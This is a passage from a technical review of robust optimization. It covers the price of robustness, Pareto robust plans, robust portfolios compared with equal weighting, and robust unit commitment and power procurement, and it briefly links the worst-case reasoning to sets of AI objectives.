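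Protection can also sacrifice very little performance. The robust cantilever arm performed only 0.24% worse than the nominal arm under the intended load. A stray force only 1% as strong as that load could make the nominal arm give 17 times as much. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski built the robust arm by rearranging the material between the nominal arm's 12 joints, without using any more of the 81 possible positions.

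### When a smaller set lowers the price

The NETLIB and antenna studies mostly compared protection with no protection. Bertsimas and Sim used their budget of uncertainty to measure how the price of robustness changes between those extremes.

The first test in "The Price of Robustness" was a knapsack problem, in which the planner picks the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight may be wrong by up to 10%. Full protection reduced the value of the load by 5.5%. This loss is smaller than the 9% for the lorry with identical crates because the planner can leave out the items worth least for their weight. Setting Γ to about 37 cut the loss by nearly three quarters, to 1.54%, and the probability of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57%.

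PILOT4 gave a very different result. Bertsimas and Sim allowed its uncertain coefficients to be wrong by 2%, and full protection worsened the objective by about 7%. This is consistent with the NETLIB study's figure of less than 1%, since the errors are 20 times larger. But relaxing the protection to a violation bound of about 2% for each constraint still left the objective 6.9% worse.

| Problem | Size of errors | Uncertain terms per constraint | Price with the box | Price with a smaller set |
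|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 10% | 200 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| PILOT4 | 2% | at most 29 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Antenna | 0.1% | 40 | 510% | 260% |

The number of uncertain terms explains most of the difference between the knapsack and PILOT4, since a 1% violation bound requires protection against 17% of 200 terms but nearly half of 29. The terms in PILOT4 are also very unequal, which leaves even less room for errors to cancel. The constraint described earlier has 27 uncertain coefficients, but in the nominal solution 20 of them multiply variables that are zero. The two largest of the other seven terms account for 74% of the total, so protecting against only two errors takes about three quarters of the full margin. The square-root rule gives a Γ of about 13, which exceeds the seven nonzero terms, so using it doesn't reduce the margin in that constraint.

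### A portfolio that jumps

Bertsimas and Sim also simulated an investor choosing among 150 stocks with independent returns. The average return rises from 15% for the safest stock to 20% for the riskiest, and the range around that average widens from ±2.4 to ±29 percentage points.

With Γ = 0, the investor puts everything into the riskiest stock. As Γ increases, the money spreads out, and at about 17 the portfolio contains all 150 stocks, with less money in the riskier ones. The portfolio then stays the same until Γ reaches about 40, when all the money moves into the safest stock.

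The jump occurs because the spread portfolio's guaranteed return keeps falling as Γ grows, while the safest stock's never falls below 12.7%. The spread portfolio has an average return of 16.8%, and its guarantee falls by about 0.1 percentage points for each unit of Γ, because each unit allows one more stock to do as badly as possible. The two guarantees are equal at a Γ of about 40, and beyond that the safest stock has the better one.

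The investor gains little from this extra protection. Just before the jump, the chance that the spread portfolio misses its guaranteed return is already below 0.1%. The jump lowers the average return from 16.8% to 15% and nearly doubles its standard deviation, because no other holdings offset a single stock's losses. An investor who chose the largest set for safety would get a portfolio that most people would call riskier. These returns are artificial, though, and real stocks tend to fall together.

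### The part of the price that planners can avoid

Some robust plans also give up performance for no benefit. Suppose a firm must choose among three contracts. The first earns £20 if the forecast is correct and nothing in the worst case. The second earns £10 whatever happens. The third earns £18 if the forecast is correct and £10 in the worst case. The second and third contracts have the same worst case, so both solve the robust problem, and the solver may return either. The measured price of robustness is 50% for the second contract and 10% for the third.

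In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, Iancu and Trichakis (2014) showed that the classical method can produce plans like the second contract. They call a plan with the best worst case Pareto robustly optimal if no other plan does at least as well for every value in the uncertainty set and better for some value.

When the objective is linear in the data, a planner can find such a plan in two steps:

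1. Solve the robust problem to find the best worst-case value.
2. Among the plans that achieve this value, choose the one that performs best at some point inside the set, such as the nominal value.

To see why this works, suppose another plan did at least as well throughout the set and better somewhere. Its advantage would be a linear function that is never negative on the set. Such a function can't be zero at an interior point unless it is zero everywhere. The other plan would therefore also do better at the chosen point, and the second step would have picked it instead. This argument requires the chosen point to be in the interior. In the California plan, import prices could only rise above the forecast, so the forecast is on the edge of the set and the planner would have to use another point.

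Iancu and Trichakis tested the idea on portfolio, inventory and project-management problems. The improved plans did significantly better than classical robust ones, with no loss in the worst case. The extra step matters when the objective itself is uncertain. It can't reduce the prices measured for the knapsack and PILOT4, where only the constraints are uncertain, because all optimal robust solutions to such a problem have the same objective value.

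Wait-and-see decisions make the choice harder. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simplified radiotherapy plan. A doctor gives two doses of 20 to 40 units each. Two parts of a tumour each need a total of 50 to 60 units, and a measurement between the doses reveals how much each part needs. Healthy tissue receives a fixed fraction of the total dose, so the doctor wants to keep the total as low as possible. The table gives the total dose under three plans.

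| Doses the two parts need | First dose 25, second adjusted | First dose 35, second adjusted | First dose 35, second fixed at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

All three plans have the same worst case. If the doctor fixes both doses in advance, every robust plan gives 60 units in every case, so none is better than another and any first dose from 20 to 40 passes the Pareto test. But a first dose of 35 rules out a total below 55, because the second dose must be at least 20. Once the doctor can adjust the second dose, only first doses of 30 or less avoid this waste. Affine rules may be enough to achieve the best worst case in special circumstances, but Bertsimas and colleagues note that doing well in the other cases seems to require rules with bends more often. They also found substantially better results outside the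 worst case in a facility location test.

### Errors chosen by the experimenter

All these experiments used assumed errors rather than measured ones. The NETLIB rule uses a coefficient's digits to decide whether it is uncertain, but a coefficient with many digits may be an exact unit conversion, and a round number may be a guess. The coefficient 0.946049 appears twice in the PILOT4 constraint. Both copies probably come from the same source and would have the same error, but the random trials gave them independent errors.

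Assuming that errors are independent can completely change the result. If every weight in the nominal antenna were 0.1% too large, the response would grow by 0.1%, and the sidelobe level would still round to 0.018. The design fails only when the errors differ from ring to ring. In the PILOT4 constraint, by contrast, a shared error is the worst case, because the large positive term is exact and all the uncertain terms have the same sign.

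Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that the errors in PILOT4 have a meaningful distribution, because the problem describes a single decision with one set of true values.

The evidence of fragility is convincing despite these doubts, because few planners could rule out errors of 0.01%. The measured prices are less informative, since they depend heavily on the size of error the researchers chose. For PILOT4, the price was under 1% with errors of 0.1% and about 7% with errors of 2%, and the NETLIB file doesn't indicate which error size is closer to the truth. The file also doesn't record what happened when anyone used the plan, so the study can't show how often the nominal solution would have failed in practice.

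## Robust portfolios against simple rules on historical returns

The NETLIB experiments tested plans against errors the researchers invented. Investment allows a harder test, with real forecasting errors, because a researcher can build a portfolio from the returns known at some past date and look up what it later earned.

### Why estimated returns mislead

Markowitz introduced mean–variance choice in 1952. The investor divides money among assets to maximize

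average return − (γ/2) × variance,

where γ measures the investor's dislike of risk. The calculation needs each asset's average return, its variance and its covariances with the other assets. Investors usually estimate all of these from past returns.

Small errors in the estimated average returns can change the portfolio enormously. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives the example of two assets that both return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into it, funded by selling short 535% of the second. Because the assets move almost together, this combination looks like a nearly riskless way to earn an extra 1%, but the extra 1% is only an estimation error.

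### Fourteen models against equal weighting

The published version of that paper, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), compares 14 portfolio models with a rule that needs no estimates, which is to put 1/N of the money into each of N assets. It uses seven sets of monthly returns, including American industries and international stock indexes. Each test is a rolling one:

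1. Estimate the model's inputs from the last 120 months.
2. Compute the portfolio and record its return in the following month.
3. Add that month to the data, drop the oldest one and repeat.

DeMiguel and colleagues judged the results mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. They also measured turnover (the share of wealth traded each month) and the certainty-equivalent return (the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio).

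None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weighting on any of the three measures. The 2006 draft gives these monthly Sharpe ratios:

| Data | Mean–variance, all returns known in advance | Mean–variance, rolling test | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Size and value portfolios, with four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

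In the sector data, equal weighting earned half of the best Sharpe ratio attainable in sample, but more than twice the ratio that the optimized portfolio achieved out of sample. These two comparisons illustrate, with real data, the introduction's distinction between the price of robustness and the out-of-sample cost.

The optimized portfolios were also impossible to hold. In the industry data, individual weights ranged from about −3,800,000% to +970,000%. The method divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 100%, and when that sum is close to zero, the weights become extremely large.

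Models that ignored average returns did much better. With short selling banned, the minimum-variance portfolio, which uses only variances and covariances, had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in four of the six datasets the draft reports, although only one of those differences was statistically significant. Its turnover was also usually higher than that of equal weighting.

One of the models was a robust portfolio by Garlappi, Uppal and Wang, which protects against a set of possible average returns. DeMiguel and colleagues did not report its results separately because they reasoned that it is a weighted average of the mean–variance and minimum-variance portfolios, so must perform between the two. This is true of the average return if the weights are fixed, but a mixture can have a higher Sharpe ratio than either of its parts because their risks partly offset each other. The study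 is therefore weaker evidence against robust portfolios than against the other models.

### How much history an optimizer needs

For an investor who knows the true averages and covariances, the value of the best portfolio is proportional to its squared Sharpe ratio, S². If the investor has to estimate the N averages from M months of data, the errors reduce this value by N/M on the same scale. Mean–variance choice therefore beats equal weighting, on average, only if

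M > N/(S² − E²),

where E is the Sharpe ratio of equal weighting.

If S is 0.15 a month and E is 0.12, the formula requires about 3,090 months for 25 assets and 6,170 for 50. DeMiguel and colleagues published similar figures for the American stock market: around 3,000 and 6,000 months, or 250 and 500 years.

Errors in the covariances do far less damage than errors in the average returns. With the same Sharpe ratios and 25 assets, the full formula in the 2006 draft gives about 3,240 months when the investor must estimate everything, but only 152 when the average returns are known. A simulation from July 2026, *Portfolio optimization vs equal weight*, also attributes most of the harm to errors in the average returns.

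The 500-year figure depends on how much better the best portfolio is, though it is often quoted as if it always held. If S were 0.40 and E were 0.20, a portfolio of 25 assets would need only 208 months of data. The formula also assumes that returns follow the same distribution throughout, which is implausible over 250 years.

One remedy is to optimize over fewer assets, which requires fewer estimates. In *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025), the investor picks a strategy, computes how many assets to hold and then selects them.

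### The defence of optimization

Kritzman, Page and Turkington's *In Defense of Optimization* (2025) restates a reply they first published in 2010. They blame the poor results of optimized portfolios on the forecasts, which simply extended the average returns of the last few years. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* repeats their example from February 2009. Over the previous five years, American shares had returned −5.66% and bonds about 3%. An optimizer using those averages would assume that shares were riskier than bonds and would also return less, which no sensible investor believed.

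Their own test covered 13 datasets and more than 50,000 portfolios. Turkington explains in Benefits Canada that they either ignored average returns, which leads to the minimum-variance portfolio, or averaged returns over long periods, such as 50 years. With these inputs, the optimized portfolios usually beat equal weighting out of sample.

Later studies disagree about whether other rules beat equal weighting. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison and found that changing the length of the data window or the holding period did not make the other rules systematically better than equal weighting. Li, in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, tested 13 rules that other researchers had reported as better than equal weighting. The rules beat it on a popular set of 25 American stock portfolios, but the result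 reversed across a large number of datasets. By contrast, Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, found that an investor with modest forecasting ability gains substantially from mean–variance choice, and gains more when there are more assets.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because both found that recent average returns are a bad input. The defenders got their improvement by replacing them. An uncertainty set drawn around a bad estimate is still centred in the wrong place, so better estimates may help more than a better set.

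### Sets around the average returns

In robust portfolio choice, the investor picks the mix of assets with the best worst-case result over a set of possible average returns and covariances. Tütüncü and Koenig (2004) do this in *Robust Asset Allocation* with sets derived from historical data. Their sets are boxes, with separate limits on each average and each covariance.

Iyengar and Goldfarb, in *Robust Portfolio Selection*, use regression to size the uncertainty set. They regress each asset's returns on a few market-wide factors, which gives a confidence interval for the asset's average return. Together the intervals form a box, which is the uncertainty set for average returns. The investor chooses the confidence level, and a higher level makes the portfolio more conservative.

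If each interval has 95% confidence and the errors are independent, the box for 40 assets has only a 13% chance of containing all the true averages. Each interval needs 99.87% confidence for the box to reach 95%. The model also needs a set for how strongly each asset responds to the factors. *Robust portfolio selection based on a joint ellipsoidal uncertainty set* (Lu, 2011) points out that the actual confidence of the two sets combined is unknown and can be much higher than intended.

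Lu mainly complains that these portfolios put nearly all the money into a few assets, which is surprising for a method meant to reduce risk. Lu suspects that the box shape is the cause. To see how a box can do this, suppose the investor estimates the returns of the two assets from the start of this section at 9% and 8%, and allows for errors either in a box or in a disc, which is an ellipsoidal set with equal margins. The table shows how the invested money is divided between the two assets, with any remainder held as cash.

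| Half-width or radius (percentage points) | Box | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 635% and −535% | 635% and −535% |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | 94% and 6% |
| 3 | 100% and 0% | 62% and 38% |
| 6 | 100% and 0% | 56% and 44% |

The box and the disc both quickly remove the absurd short position. As the box grows, everything stays in the asset with the higher estimate until the investor holds only cash. Spreading money across both assets reduces the total allowance for error under the disc but not under the box, so only the disc moves the portfolio towards the equal split that is right for identical assets.

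Lu replaced Goldfarb and Iyengar's separate sets with one ellipsoid for all the parameters, sized to have exactly the chosen confidence level. In back-tests, the resulting portfolio was fairly diversified, grew faster than the one built from the separate sets, and had lower transaction costs.

Polyhedral uncertainty sets, which have flat faces, can also avoid concentrated portfolios, provided they aren't plain boxes. In *Robust optimization and portfolio selection*, Gregory, Darby-Dowman and Mitra (2011) measured the cost of robustness for an investor who maximizes return, using polyhedral sets with bounds set in several ways. Their robust portfolios were well diversified, both in the number of assets and in the weights.

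Diversification doesn't guarantee better performance. *Portfolio selection under uncertainty* (Caçador, Dias and Godinho, 2019) compared portfolios that minimize worst-case regret with portfolios that maximize the worst-case result. The regret-based portfolios generally did better. They also beat most non-robust portfolios, but not the minimum-variance portfolio.

### Robustness as shrinkage

Some robust portfolios are older methods in a new form. Estimation errors in the averages have the same pattern of covariances as the returns themselves, only M times smaller, so an ellipsoid with that pattern is a natural choice. If its radius is κ, a portfolio with standard deviation σ has a worst-case average return of

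estimated return − κσ/√M.

The extra term penalizes σ, which the investor already dislikes. An ordinary mean–variance investor with risk aversion γ + κ/(σ√M) instead of γ would choose the same portfolio. Enlarging the set therefore only moves a fully invested portfolio towards the minimum-variance one.

Statisticians get the same effect through shrinkage, which pulls all the estimated averages towards a common value. Scherer argued in 2007 that robust portfolio optimization is equivalent to shrinkage. The argument holds for this ellipsoid, but a box or a differently shaped ellipsoid can lead to portfolios that no change in risk aversion would produce.

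The same formula shows how easily the set becomes too large. For ten quantities, 95% coverage needs a radius of 4.28, as before. With 120 months of data, dividing by √120 gives 0.39, so every portfolio with an estimated monthly Sharpe ratio below 0.39 has a negative worst-case return, and an investor who can hold cash would reject it. The equally weighted portfolios in the earlier table had ratios of 0.13 to 0.19, so a standard confidence level can make the set much larger than the size at which the investor stops investing.

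Ceria and Stubbs (2006) considered such worst cases too pessimistic for a fully invested portfolio, because they can lower every asset's return at once. Ceria and Stubbs required the errors to cancel out overall. If the errors are otherwise independent and equally large, the safety margin then depends only on the portfolio's distance from equal weighting.

### The limit of very large sets

Equal weighting is also the answer to a robust problem. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, consider an investor who minimizes the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of radius κ around the distribution of past returns. For a broad class of risk measures, including conditional value at risk, they prove that

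worst-case risk = nominal risk + Cκ‖w‖.

C is a constant that depends on the risk measure, and ‖w‖ measures how concentrated the portfolio is. In one version of the theorem, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for a single asset, 0.71 for an equal split between two assets and 0.32 for an equal split among ten.

The proof starts from the ball's limit on how far returns can move on average. A standard inequality converts this into a limit of Cκ‖w‖ on the added risk. Pflug and colleagues then construct a distribution that reaches this limit by adding losses to the bad scenarios, with the largest losses on the largest holdings. An equal split has no large holdings for these losses to fall on. As κ grows, Cκ‖w‖ outweighs any evidence from past returns, and the best portfolio approaches equal weighting.

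In another version, which measures distance differently, ‖w‖ is the largest single weight. Equal weighting is then exactly optimal beyond a finite radius. Pflug and colleagues tested this on 151 weekly returns of seven indexes, including shares, Treasury bonds and gold, from 2007 to 2010. The theorem guarantees that equal weighting is optimal above a radius of 0.073, but in their data it was already optimal at 0.026. That radius lets the seven weekly returns shift by a total of 2.6 percentage points on average, or about 0.37 points each. For an index with a weekly standard deviation of 3%, the average of 151 returns has a standard error of 0.24 points. The data therefore stop affecting the portfolio at a radius not much larger than sampling error.

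Pflug and colleagues see the success of equal weighting in back-tests as a sign that the usual models of returns are too inaccurate for the optimizers that rely on them. They don't recommend equal weighting in general.

The theorem also depends on treating every asset as equally uncertain. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, note that investors can often estimate each asset's own distribution accurately. If only the links between assets are unknown, then in the worst case all the assets do badly together, and the portfolio's conditional value at risk is the weighted average of the assets' own. Diversifying gives no protection in that case, so without short selling, putting everything into the single safest asset minimizes the worst-case risk.

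Other shapes lead to other portfolios. The table shows what a fully invested portfolio approaches as the set grows without changing shape. In the example, the margin of error for the average return is 2 points for the first asset and 3 for the second.

| Set | Portfolio in the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Only the asset with the smallest margin | 100% and 0% |
| Budget of one error at a time | Weights inversely proportional to the margins | 60% and 40% |
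| Ellipsoid with independent errors | Weights inversely proportional to the squared margins | 69% and 31% |
| Wasserstein ball that treats all assets alike | Equal weights | 50% and 50% |

A planner who makes the set very large to be safe is therefore still choosing a portfolio, because the set's shape determines which one the optimizer picks once the estimates no longer matter. None of these portfolios is the cautious choice in every situation. Collins points out that even equal weighting depends on how the planner lists the options. With two bonds and three stocks, N could be five if each asset counts separately, or two if each asset class does.

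The result also depends on whether the set treats doing nothing as uncertain. *Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the theorem to charitable donations and argues that it counts against paralysis. If doing nothing is as uncertain as the other options, it receives 1/N of the money. But if one option has a certain value, such as a bank deposit, the robust choice under each of the first three sets in the table is to put everything into that option once the set is large enough. *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization* (Carassus and Wiesel, 2023) proves that as the ball grows, an investor who maximizes expected utility moves towards the strategy with the smallest norm. Under the usual norms, that strategy is equal weighting if the weights must add up to one, and investing nothing if the investor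 may stay out of the market.

The guaranteed gain of an AI system's options has the same feature, because the default always scores zero, like a deposit with a known return.

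## Simulated and operating power systems

The evidence on robust scheduling in power systems comes mainly from simulation, because researchers can't rerun a past day on a real grid with different power plants switched on. In finance, they can look up what a portfolio would have earned.

### Choosing tomorrow's power plants

A large power plant can take hours to start, so a grid operator decides a day ahead which plants will run in each hour. Engineers call this decision the unit commitment problem. A plant that is on usually has to stay on for some hours, keep its output above a minimum and change that output gradually. The operator chooses the plants before knowing the next day's demand or wind, then adjusts their output every few minutes during the day. This adjustment is called dispatch.

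The on/off choices are here-and-now decisions and the output levels are wait-and-see decisions. Bertsimas, Litvinov, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, look for the schedule that minimizes

commitment cost + the largest value, over all demands in the set, of the cheapest dispatch cost for that demand.

The commitment cost covers starting plants and keeping them on. In each hour, demand at location i may differ from its forecast by up to dᵢ, and a budget limits the errors together:

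Σ |error at location i| / dᵢ ≤ Γ.

The solution method, like column-and-constraint generation, finds a schedule, adds the demand that makes that schedule most expensive, and solves the problem again. It can add the demand as a new case or as a constraint on cost.

Finding the worst demand is the hard part. Replacing the dispatch problem with its dual turns the search into a single maximization, but the objective then multiplies the unknown demands by the unknown dual variables, which act as prices at each location. Morales-España, Lorca and de Weerdt (2018), in *Robust unit commitment with dispatchable wind power*, note that this problem is NP-hard and that planners often use approximate methods. One such method fixes the demands and solves for the prices, then fixes the prices and solves for the demands, and repeats. It can stop at a demand that is bad but not the worst, which leaves the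 schedule with less protection than the set implies.

The difficulty disappears when only wind is uncertain, the set is a box, and the operator may throw away surplus wind. Any dispatch that works with little wind also works with more, so the worst case is the lowest wind at every site, and the operator can plan for that case alone. In tests by Morales-España and colleagues, planning this way took 14 seconds, compared with 184 seconds for a budgeted set.

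### The New England study

Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues tested their model on the New England grid, which had 312 generating units. They compared it with a reserve-adjustment rule, which schedules plants for the forecast demand and adds spare capacity. For each probability distribution of demand, they drew 1,000 sets of loads and dispatched both schedules against them. Any shortage cost $5,000 per megawatt-hour.

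| Budgets tried | Largest saving in dispatch cost | Largest saving in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Across the full range | 2.7% | 1.19% |
| Near the square root of the number of loads | 6.96% | 5.48% |

The robust schedule usually cost less than the reserve rule, although at some budgets in the first row it cost more. The reserve rule's costs were also 8 to 14 times as volatile. The savings in total cost are smaller, probably because having plants ready costs more under the robust schedule. All four figures are the best among the budgets tried, but a real operator has to pick a budget before the day begins.

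### How protection can save money

As with the lorry and its fine, protection can save money when a failure is expensive. In an invented example, an operator forecasts demand of 1,000 MW for one hour, and the plants already scheduled can supply 1,030 MW. Keeping another plant on would cost $5,000. Demand is equally likely to be 950, 1,000 or 1,050 MW, so without the extra plant the operator is 20 MW short a third of the time. If a shortage costs $5,000 per megawatt-hour, going without the plant costs about $33,000 on average, far more than keeping it on.

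The result depends on the penalty. At $500 per megawatt-hour, the average shortage would cost about $3,300 and the operator would do better without the plant. The two options break even at $750. A high penalty may well be right, since the damage from a blackout far exceeds the price of the missing electricity, but the New England percentages depend partly on the penalty chosen.

Simulation results also depend on how the simulated loads vary. If the loads are independent, budgets near the square root of the number of loads will look good and full budgets will look wasteful.

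A heatwave, like the lorry's faulty scale, shifts every load in the same direction. If it raises demand 100 MW above the forecast, the operator with 30 MW to spare is 70 MW short, which costs $350,000 for the hour. The larger New England savings are therefore weak evidence for using such small budgets on a real grid, where weather affects many loads together.

### Studies that found robust schedules too expensive

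A reserve rule is also a fairly weak baseline. *Toward Cost-Efficient and Reliable Unit Commitment Under Uncertainty* (Pandžić, Dvorkin and colleagues, 2015) compared robust schedules with stochastic ones, which minimize average cost over a sample of scenarios. The study used a standard test network with 19 wind farms and tested each schedule against roughly 2,000 simulated wind outcomes. Unmet demand cost $10,000 per megawatt-hour, twice the New England penalty.

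They also tested two interval schedules. The ordinary interval method minimizes the cost of the central forecast but requires the plants to cope if wind jumps between its lower and upper bounds within an hour, which almost never happens. Pandžić and colleagues' improved version limits the jump to the steepest hourly change in any of their scenarios. The table shows the largest extra cost of each method compared with the stochastic schedule.

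| Share of energy from wind | Improved interval | Robust, full budget | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Any level up to 50% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 39% |

The cautious schedules waste wind as well as fuel. A running plant has a minimum output, so an operator who switches on many plants in case the wind drops may be unable to use the wind power when it blows. In one case with 50% wind, the ordinary interval schedule wasted an average of 3,294 megawatt-hours of wind energy.

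The robust and ordinary interval schedules always met demand, while the stochastic schedule fell short at almost every level of wind. The stochastic schedule was still the cheapest, even with the penalties for unmet demand included, but an operator who thinks a blackout costs much more than $10,000 per megawatt-hour could reasonably prefer the robust schedule.

The robust schedule's cost fell as the budget grew from zero, then rose when the budget let more than 8 of the 19 wind farms deviate together. With the budget that minimized its cost, the robust schedule beat the improved interval schedule in two of the 20 cases, but in one of those two it left demand unmet more often and by a larger amount. Pandžić and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to find that budget before solving the problem.

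An experiment by Morales-España and colleagues helps reconcile these results with New England's because it includes both a weak competing method and a strong one. The researchers scheduled 54 conventional plants on another standard network and tested each schedule on 1,000 new wind scenarios.

| Schedule | Average cost | Highest cost | Broken limits | Wind thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | $1,024,000 | $5,793,000 | 698 | 0.40% |
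| Robust, box | $813,000 | $962,000 | 0 | 1.05% |
| Robust, budget | $817,000 | $960,000 | 0 | 1.11% |
| Stochastic, 30 scenarios | $764,000 | $875,000 | 0 | 0.16% |
| Combined, 5 scenarios | $766,000 | $883,000 | 0 | 0.21% |

The robust schedules cost about a fifth less than the forecast-only schedule and 6 to 7% more than the stochastic one. So whether a robust schedule looks cheap or expensive depends on the schedule it is compared with. The forecast-only schedule is an even weaker baseline than the New England one, because it has no reserve.

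The robust schedules also had a higher cost than the stochastic one in the worst simulated scenario, which is odd because they are meant to protect against the worst case. The likely reason is that the scheduling model credited the operator with $300 for each megawatt-hour of wind used, while the reported costs charge $300 for each megawatt-hour wasted. The two accounts differ by $300 times the available wind, which no schedule can change. Switching between them therefore shifts every schedule's average cost by the same amount, and a stochastic planner chooses the same schedule under either. A robust planner may not, because the worst day is calm under the credit but may be windy under the charge. The robust schedules were thus chosen to limit costs on calm days, but the reported costs included charges for wasted wind on windy ones.

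This would also explain a result that Morales-España and colleagues call surprising. When they set the $300 to zero, which makes the two accounts identical, the robust schedules had about the same average cost as the stochastic ones.

A set of admissible AI objectives has the same weakness. Adding a constant to one objective doesn't change which actions score highest under it, but it can change which objective is the worst case. Measuring each option by its gain over the default removes the constant.

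The combined schedule in the last row gives 90% of the weight to the average cost over a few scenarios and 10% to the worst case, and it must remain workable in that worst case. It nearly matched the stochastic schedule's cost with five scenarios instead of 30, and took 51 seconds to compute instead of 981.

### Sets that follow the weather

Another way to reduce the cost is to leave out of the set any cases that the weather can't produce. *Adaptive Robust Optimization with Dynamic Uncertainty Sets for Multi-Period Economic Dispatch* (Lorca and Sun, 2014) introduced dynamic uncertainty sets, in which the range for each period depends on what happened in earlier periods.

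Suppose the wind speed's distance from its seasonal norm is 0.9 times its distance five minutes earlier, plus or minus an error of at most 0.2 metres per second. Over time, the wind can drift up to 2 metres per second from the norm in either direction. A static box must include that whole range in every period. If the wind is now 1 metre per second above the norm, a dynamic set includes only values between 0.7 and 1.1 above it five minutes later. The full model links several wind farms in this way, so a lull at one site changes the range at its neighbours. It also limits the errors with a budget.

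*Recent Advances in Solving AC OPF & Robust UC* (Sun, 2017) reports tests with a year of real wind speeds at four sites. Robust dispatch with dynamic sets cost 7.1% less on average than look-ahead dispatch, which plans several periods ahead using forecasts alone. Its costs also had a 41.2% lower standard deviation, and it incurred penalties about half as often. Dynamic sets also gave better trade-offs than static sets that ignored links over time. The tests only adjusted plants already running, so they don't measure how much dynamic sets would save in the day-ahead schedule.

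Principal component analysis is another way to leave out implausible cases. It finds the few patterns that account for most of the joint movement in past data, such as wind falling across a whole region. The planner can then limit the size of each pattern instead of each location's error. *Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (2023) builds a set this way for demand and wind and tests it on realistic data for the New York grid. The schedule balances the payments fixed a day ahead against a robust estimate of the extra payments that volatile conditions could cause. In the tests, the schedule protected consumers from high costs in adverse conditions.

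### Plans that rely on foresight

In the two-stage model, the operator chooses the whole day's output after seeing the whole day's demand, but a real operator sees demand hour by hour. Sun gives an example in which this difference makes a schedule fail.

Two towns, A and B, each have a plant producing 12 MW. Each plant can change its output by at most 1 MW per period, and the line between the towns carries at most 1 MW. Each town needs 12 MW in the first period. In the second, they need 25 MW in total, and either town may need anything from 10 to 15 MW.

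The two-stage model accepts this schedule. If town A will need 15 MW, its plant rises to 13 MW in the first period and 14 MW in the second, and the last megawatt comes from town B. But this requires the operator to know in the first period which town will need more power in the second. Without that knowledge, at least one of the plants will be at 12 MW or less after the first period. That plant can reach only 13 MW in the second. Even with 1 MW from the other town, its own town may be a megawatt short.

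Multistage models avoid this error by letting each decision depend only on what the operator has seen so far. The exact problem is too hard to solve for a large grid, so *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Lorca, Sun and colleagues, 2015) uses a simplified form of affine rule. In tests that included a real network with 2,736 connection points, its model could significantly outperform both forecast-based and two-stage robust schedules in cost and reliability. *Multistage Robust Unit Commitment with Dynamic Uncertainty Sets and Energy Storage* (2016) adds storage and dynamic sets for wind and solar power to this approach.

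### The price of robustness when buying power

The California procurement study from the introduction covers a much longer horizon. Jaradat and colleagues reported a price of robustness of up to 15%, but that figure includes the allowance for bad prices. They also calculated the cost of three of the plans at forecast prices and tested those plans on 157 price paths. Most of the paths were random mixtures of the buyer's six price projections with added fluctuations.

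| Share of prices that can go wrong together | Cost at forecast prices | Average simulated cost | Average cost in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 8% | $5.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 40% | $5.8 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.8 billion |

At forecast prices, the price of robustness is about 6% with the smaller budget and 12% with the larger one. In the simulations, the robust plans cost about 8% and 14% more on average. They cost more even in the worst 5% of cases, where protection should help most.

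Jaradat and colleagues nevertheless recommend considering a moderate budget, because they compare each plan's bad outcomes with its own cost at forecast prices. By that measure, the average overrun in the worst 5% of cases falls from 1.3% to 0.6% with the smaller budget. A buyer who has promised customers a fixed rate may value the smaller overrun. But a plan can improve on this measure just by costing more at forecast prices. On these figures, a buyer who wants lower bills in a bad year would do better with the nominal plan.

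The uncertainty set probably contains price patterns that the simulations rarely produce. It allows import prices to rise in the hours when the buyer is importing and export prices to fall in the hours when it is exporting. In the simulations, the two prices move together, so imports tend to be cheaper when exports earn less. The simulated paths also stay close to the projections the planners took their forecast from, which favours the nominal plan. A market collapse outside the range of all six projections could reverse the ranking.

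The robust plans reduced the buyer's dependence on the market. In the worst 5% of cases, imports met 4.5% of demand under the nominal plan and 3.4% under the plan with the larger budget. The plan with the smaller budget wasted more midday solar power than the nominal plan, because it exported less but still built a lot of solar capacity. With the larger budget, the plan built less solar and the waste fell.

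Jaradat and colleagues also tried a different central forecast and then widened its price ranges by half. Total cost changed little, but the mix of solar, wind and batteries changed more. A planner who looked only at the price of robustness would miss how much the set's design affects what gets built.

### What grid operators use

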